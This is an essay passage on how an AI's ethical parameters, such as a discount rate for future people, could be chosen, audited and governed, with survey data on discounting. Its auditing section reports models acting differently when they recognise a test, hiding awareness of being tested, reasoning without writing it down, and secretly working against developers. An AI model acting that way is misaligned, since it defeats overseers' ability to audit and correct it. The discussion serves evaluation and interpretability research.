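With a difference of 0.23 in b, the exchange rate is about 1.3 when a is 1, but about 10 when a is 0.1. When a is low, the model hardly reacts to the number of people involved. A slight preference between countries, combined with low sensitivity to the number of people, could therefore produce the same ratio as a strong preference combined with normal sensitivity. The logarithm also treats going from 10 people to 100 as exactly as good as going from 1 to 10. Few ethical theories imply this, so the curve may describe how a model answers questionnaires better than it describes a moral view.

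The models also could not answer that two outcomes were equally good. A model that values all lives equally but breaks ties in favour of one country would look biased when the groups are the same size. Tie-breaking alone could not explain a ratio of ten, because such a model would choose the larger group whenever the sizes differed.

It is also unclear how far these scores guide behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60% of the time. That is far too often to be chance, but the scores leave many choices unexplained. The experiments are nearly two years old, and newer models may answer differently.

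The same researchers tested how models discount the future by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. Such a model has no single discount rate to declare. Suppose it values a benefit in t years at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05t) of its present value. An auditor would find a yearly rate of 5% when asking about one year, but an average of about 2.5% when asking about 50 years. The experiment also does not reveal δ, because money can earn interest, so even someone with a δ of zero would usually prefer $1,000 sooner.

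Nobody seems to have chosen these values. The larger the models were, the more their scores resembled each other, even across different model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train the models on much of the same text. The reply to the argument for a fixed theory assumes that whoever sets the numbers holds the power, but in a trained model, nobody may have set the number in use.

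Developers can change a model's values once they have measured them. Researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. But this method also aggregated preferences, and no real citizens took part because the assembly was simulated.

### Tests and what they can confirm

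An auditor could test a declared δ by asking a model to choose between 100 units of welfare now and a larger amount in 50 years, then raising the later amount until the model switches. A model that follows a δ of 2% should switch at about 269 units, and one that follows 2.5% at about 344. That gap is wide enough to detect even if the answers vary somewhat. With a delay of one year, the switching points would be 102 and 102.5, and the auditor probably couldn't tell them apart.

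Passing the test would not prove that the model applies the same δ in real use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every situation, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which think a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative, though not exact.

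Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, which is called interpretability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly for a complete account of how its models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and translating a model's internal activity into text more practical. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

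The need for them is growing, because a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could weigh future people against present ones without writing down the rate it used.

One of the translation methods uses two copies of a model. The first describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, as they report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it,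 which an auditor of δ would want to know. The method also helped automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. The descriptions are also in words, so an auditor might learn that a model is considering later generations without learning whether it discounts them at 0.1% or 1.5%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

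Other researchers are more optimistic. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses in one open model have one main function. Zvi considers this an important advance but doubts that it will soon solve interpretability. Earlier maps of models' inner concepts also seemed clear at first, but different teams then mapped the same model and got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Even if each neuron had one clear function, δ might depend on thousands of them working together.

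Most affected people will never run such checks, so they will have to trust someone who does. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its models, training data and source code. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, which is a different task from checking what discount rate a model uses.

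### The same problem for learned aggregation

Learned preference aggregation is at least as hard to check. A reward model is usually a neural network too, so nobody can read from it how much weight it gives to each group of annotators. The chatbot trained on it may also learn something different, and Mazeika and colleagues caution against treating a reward model as a description of the chatbot's own values. An auditor therefore has to check both how well the reward model reflects the annotators and how well the chatbot reflects the reward model.

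With a declared δ, the auditor knows what to look for. If a model that supposedly follows a δ of 2% switches at 400 units instead of 269, something has gone wrong. To check an aggregate in the same way, the auditor would need the annotators' original choices, to count how often people preferred each answer and compare the result with what the chatbot does. A company may not want to release those choices.

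Machine learning causes most of the difficulty in both cases. Without it, observers can recount paper ballots, and a programmer can read a discount rate in ordinary code. To keep a fixed theory checkable, designers could therefore write its parameters in ordinary code, like the risk weights in the self-driving car, and use trained models only for factual estimates such as the probability of a collision. Auditors would still have to check those estimates. If a model consistently underestimated the danger to cyclists, the car would protect them less, even if the published weights treated every road user equally.

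## Who sets the numbers, and under what rules

A company that wants its AI to follow a fixed ethical theory still has to choose a value for δ, and people disagree about which is right. If more than one person decides, the company has to combine their opinions, which is preference aggregation again.

### Does the problem return?

This objection is a regress argument. Someone has to choose δ. If several people choose it, someone must first decide who takes part, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. People can disagree about those decisions too, so settling them requires another vote with its own rules. The regress ends only when someone decides without asking anyone else. Baum describes the democratic version as the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. The philosopher Iason Gabriel favours giving the public a say, but concedes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and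 Alignment* (2020) that voting on an AI's principles raises "the prospect of regress".

A regress does less harm if each contest is easier to settle than the last. A vote on δ has to settle only one number, and taking the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. But someone must still decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A survey of economists shows how much these choices can matter.

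In 2014, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked which discount rate an international organisation should use for public projects that affect future generations, and asked separately for δ, η, expected growth and the interest rate. Of the 185 who gave numbers, 181 recommended a discount rate, ranging from 0% to 10% with a median of 2%.

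The table combines the same answers in different ways. The last column shows the present value of the $1 million of damage that the flood barrier would prevent in 100 years. The barrier costs $100,000.

| Choice | Option | Rate | Value of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Experts in Europe (mean) | 1.91% | $151,000 |
| | Experts elsewhere (mean) | 2.60% | $77,000 |
| Measurement | Ask for the rate (median) | 2% | $138,000 |
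| | Ask for δ, η and growth, then calculate the rate (median) | 3% | $52,000 |
| Aggregation rule | Median of all recommended rates | 2% | $138,000 |
| | Mean of all recommended rates | 2.27% | $106,000 |

Only the Europeans would build the barrier. The barrier passes if the organisation asks for the rate directly, but fails if the organisation calculates the rate from the parameters.

The aggregation rule makes no difference to the barrier, but it matters for δ. The most common answer for δ was 0%, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. At these rates, a project that yields 150 units of welfare in 50 years is worth 150, 117 or 87 units today. It is therefore worth more than a project that yields 100 units now if δ is set by the most common answer or the median, but less if δ is set by the mean.

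So the objection is right that the old choices return, but they do so on a smaller scale, since every rate in the table lies between 1.9% and 3%. An organiser limited to these options could not have produced the 7% rate that American agencies use, though one who could also pick individual experts might have.

### What agreement among experts justifies

Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the experts, more than any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and the 4.5% long-term rate that Nordhaus used in 2008 was acceptable to 31%.

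This is good evidence for an official rate near 2% for long-term projects, once analysts have dealt separately with each project's risk, but weaker evidence for any exact number. The acceptable ranges of 92% of the experts overlapped with the interval from 1% to 3%, but the barrier is worth $370,000 at 1% and $52,000 at 3%.

The experts agreed much less about ethics. Their values for δ ranged from 0% to 8%. Only 38% chose 0.1% or less, so Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of a "broad consensus" for a value at or near zero.

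Most experts also departed from the Ramsey formula. Only 36 recommended the rate that their own δ, η and growth forecast implied, and the average recommendation was 1.2 percentage points lower than the formula's result. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain. A standard correction subtracts

½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²

where σ measures how much growth varies. With η = 2 and σ = 3.6%, the correction is about 0.4 points. Others argued that natural goods will become scarcer and so more valuable. Many of the people who know the two-parameter formula best would therefore add further parameters to it.

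Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Of the 46 philosophers they found with relevant expertise, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers and 11 named a discount rate. Ten of those 11 accepted 2%.

The philosophers had a lower median δ than the economists (0.075% against 0.5%) but a higher median η (1.25 against 1). The lower δ reduces the discount rate, while the higher η raises it when incomes grow. At 1.7% growth, the economists' average forecast, both pairs imply a discount rate of 2.2%. In an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, where growth varies over time, both pairs limit warming to about 1.4 °C in 2100 and put the social cost of carbon in 2020 at roughly $220 a tonne.

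This agreement would justify a government in adopting similar climate policies without first settling the philosophical dispute, but the two pairs of parameters are still not interchangeable. If growth stopped, $1 million of damage in 100 years would count as $928,000 today with the philosophers' parameters and $607,000 with the economists'. With income weights, a loss to someone with a tenth of the reference income would count about 18 times as much as the same loss at the reference income under the philosophers' η, and 10 times as much under the economists'.

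The carbon cost also depends on when the analyst takes the median. The pair 0.075% and 1.25 combines the medians of two separate lists, and none of the philosophers held both values. Nesje and colleagues also ran the model with each philosopher's own pair and took the median of the resulting climate paths. That method gives a social cost of $112 instead of $219, and warming of 1.8 °C. The economists' figure falls from $227 to $130. The two disciplines still agree, but taking the median after running the model roughly halves the carbon cost.

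Neither survey asked the general public. The economists who gave numbers included 167 men and 16 women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. A median also leaves out anyone who rejects the question. All but one of the philosophers wrote comments, and some objected to the whole framework. One proposed replacing cost-benefit analysis with a "sustainability index". An economist in the earlier survey wanted to show policymakers a set of feasible futures and let them choose.

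Ben Groom, who worked on both surveys, expected the agreement to build support for the 2023 American guidance, according to the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*. President Trump nevertheless revoked that guidance.

### Four possible setters

Designers and officials can decide quickly, and voters can sometimes remove the officials. But one person's view may be the only one that counts, as when a president changes the discount rate or a British health minister changes the NICE threshold. The designers of a self-driving car have similar power. Baum cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming. Designers could let each owner choose between speed and efficiency, but that would deny standing to everyone else affected by the pollution.

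**Expert panels** have spent more time on the problem than other people. But knowing how to forecast growth doesn't make someone an authority on what we owe our descendants, and whoever appoints a small panel can influence its answer. In 2012, a panel of 13 prominent economists advised the EPA on discounting. Eleven of them later answered a survey by Drupp and colleagues, and their median discount rate was 3%, compared with 2% for the whole sample. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but the flood barrier would pass a cost-benefit test at 2% and fail at 3%.

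**Citizens' panels** bring in people whom the experts leave out. NICE's former Citizens Council was a group of members of the public, broadly representative of British adults, who met as a kind of citizens' jury, heard from experts and wrote a report. In January 2008, NICE asked them whether and how its committees should take the severity of a disease into account, which was in effect a question about a weight. On another occasion, according to NICE, they discussed how to assess future costs and health benefits.

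NICE's Citizens Council could only advise. NICE set the question, and its board decided how to use the answer, as iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains. An institution in that position can ask about severity but avoid asking about the threshold, and it can ignore an answer it dislikes. Giving the panel a binding vote would stop the institution from ignoring the answer, but the institution would still choose the question.

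**Independent bodies** could set parameters as central banks set interest rates. Drupp and colleagues mention the committees that set those rates as a precedent for relying on specialists. The comparison is weaker for δ. In Britain, the government chooses the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it, so the Bank can be judged by whether inflation hits the target. An independent body that set δ would be choosing the goal itself, and no later data could show that a δ of 0.1% was too low.

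NICE's board was close to this model while it controlled the threshold. It resisted pressure for two decades, but it did not explain its values well. In 2020 NICE replaced its statement of principles with a shorter one. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) reports that the share of the text about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. The new document barely mentioned several rules that favoured particular groups of patients.

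Splitting the work between two bodies might be better than giving it all to one. An independent body could forecast growth and run the models, and a more representative one could choose δ and η. Gabriel describes a similar proposal for AI, in which designers may delegate low-level rules but the system's fundamental goals need stronger public endorsement. Someone would still have to decide which choices are fundamental. For example, the choice of whether to average incomes before applying η can change the carbon cost eightfold, even though it looks technical.

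### Rules for changing the numbers

Whoever sets the parameters, rules can limit how they use that power.

A requirement to use one value for all decisions stops officials from picking a convenient rate for each project, but exceptions can accumulate, as they did at NICE. By 2021 it normally discounted at 3.5% a year, but used 1.5% for some treatments with large, long-lasting benefits. Suppose a treatment costs £15,000 now and gives a patient one extra year of healthy life in 30 years. It costs about £42,000 per discounted year at the normal rate and £23,000 at the lower one, so it meets the £30,000 limit only at the lower rate. NICE also accepted up to £50,000 per QALY for some treatments at the end of life, and £100,000 to £300,000 for some rare diseases. A manufacturer could therefore gain a great deal by getting its product to qualify for one of these exceptions.

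The exceptions may have had good reasons, and a uniform rule would forbid them all. Projects also differ in risk, and Drupp and colleagues note that the correct discount rate varies from project to project if analysts discount expected benefits without first adjusting them for risk. The rule therefore suits δ and η better than it suits the whole discount rate, because a government can hold both parameters constant and still give a risky benefit less weight than a safe one.

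*Fixing the value before anyone knows the results* stops officials from choosing it to get the result they want. If they choose the rate before engineers have costed the flood barrier, they cannot aim just below its break-even rate of 2.3%. The rule only partly prevents abuse, because a coal company knows without any calculation that it wants a high rate. The rule also prevents people from learning from the results. Dasgupta's objection to Stern's η, for example, rested on the saving rate it implied, and ignoring such evidence would be foolish. A better rule would allow revisions but apply them only to later projects.

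A government can also *publish results for several values*, as Germany's environment agency does for the cost of carbon. This makes it harder to hide that a decision depends on one parameter. Readers of the GIVE estimates, for example, can see which carbon policies pass at all four discount rates. The method soon becomes unwieldy, since four values each of δ and η, with and without income weights, make 32 results. It also leaves the final choice open. A minister can pick the result that suits them, and an AI that has to act immediately needs a single value.

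*Delays and supermajorities* protect against sudden changes. If Trump's order had taken a year to come into force, the 2023 guidance would have covered most final rules for 13 months instead of one. The same delay would slow the correction of a mistake. Supermajorities also give extra power to whoever sets the first value. If four of the five parties, which want rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 7%, must agree to any change, a rate that starts at 3% stays there even though three of them want it lower. A rate of 1% would also stay in place, although three want it higher. Either kind of rule would need to be in a statute or a constitution, because it gives no protection if one official can repeal it.

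*Notice to affected groups* prevents quiet changes like the one on COBRA's help page. It takes time, and it reaches organised groups most easily. A health service can write to a drug's manufacturer, but not to the unknown patients who will lose care to pay for the drug, or to people not yet born. A proxy for future generations could object to a higher δ before it took effect, but somebody would have to decide how much the objection counts.

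### May anyone impose a single theory?

All these safeguards apply after somebody has chosen the moral theory, and Gabriel objects to that choice. People hold many reasonable but conflicting moral views, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even if designers found the true moral theory, they probably could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument. An AI built on it would impose the designers' values on people who disagree, which could become domination if the technology is powerful.

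Gabriel would instead look for principles that people widely consider fair. One source is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment about what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. A third is voting and public discussion. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that the principles such processes produce are the right target for AI because they meet a standard of public justification. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest impartial deliberation as a way to find them.

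The best reply is that every alternative imposes something too. Baum concludes that aggregation at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) finds that democratic methods also struggle to prevent illegitimate coercion. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further and argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions for AI all lack political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

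The reply is stronger when the choice affects future people. If today's voters choose a δ of 3%, they impose it on people living a century from now, who cannot object. A theory with a δ of zero protects those people but burdens the living. Gabriel accepts part of this point. He warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies approved of serious injustices.

The reply shows that aggregation also imposes values, but this doesn't entitle a company to pick a theory on its own. People alive today can object, and the company owes them a justification they could accept. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and they also favour safeguards against any one actor monopolising AI. Baum's hybrid would also give the public some influence, within limits set by total welfare.

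The surveys suggest another possibility, to seek consensus on the number instead of the theory. Economists and philosophers accepted 2% although they disagreed about the ethics behind it. One philosopher thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to favour people near and dear to us, while another stressed a duty not to harm future generations, according to University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. This resembles an overlapping consensus, but Gabriel also requires such a consensus to be inclusive and stable, and only academics took part in these surveys. To find out whether other people accept the number, a government would have to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers.
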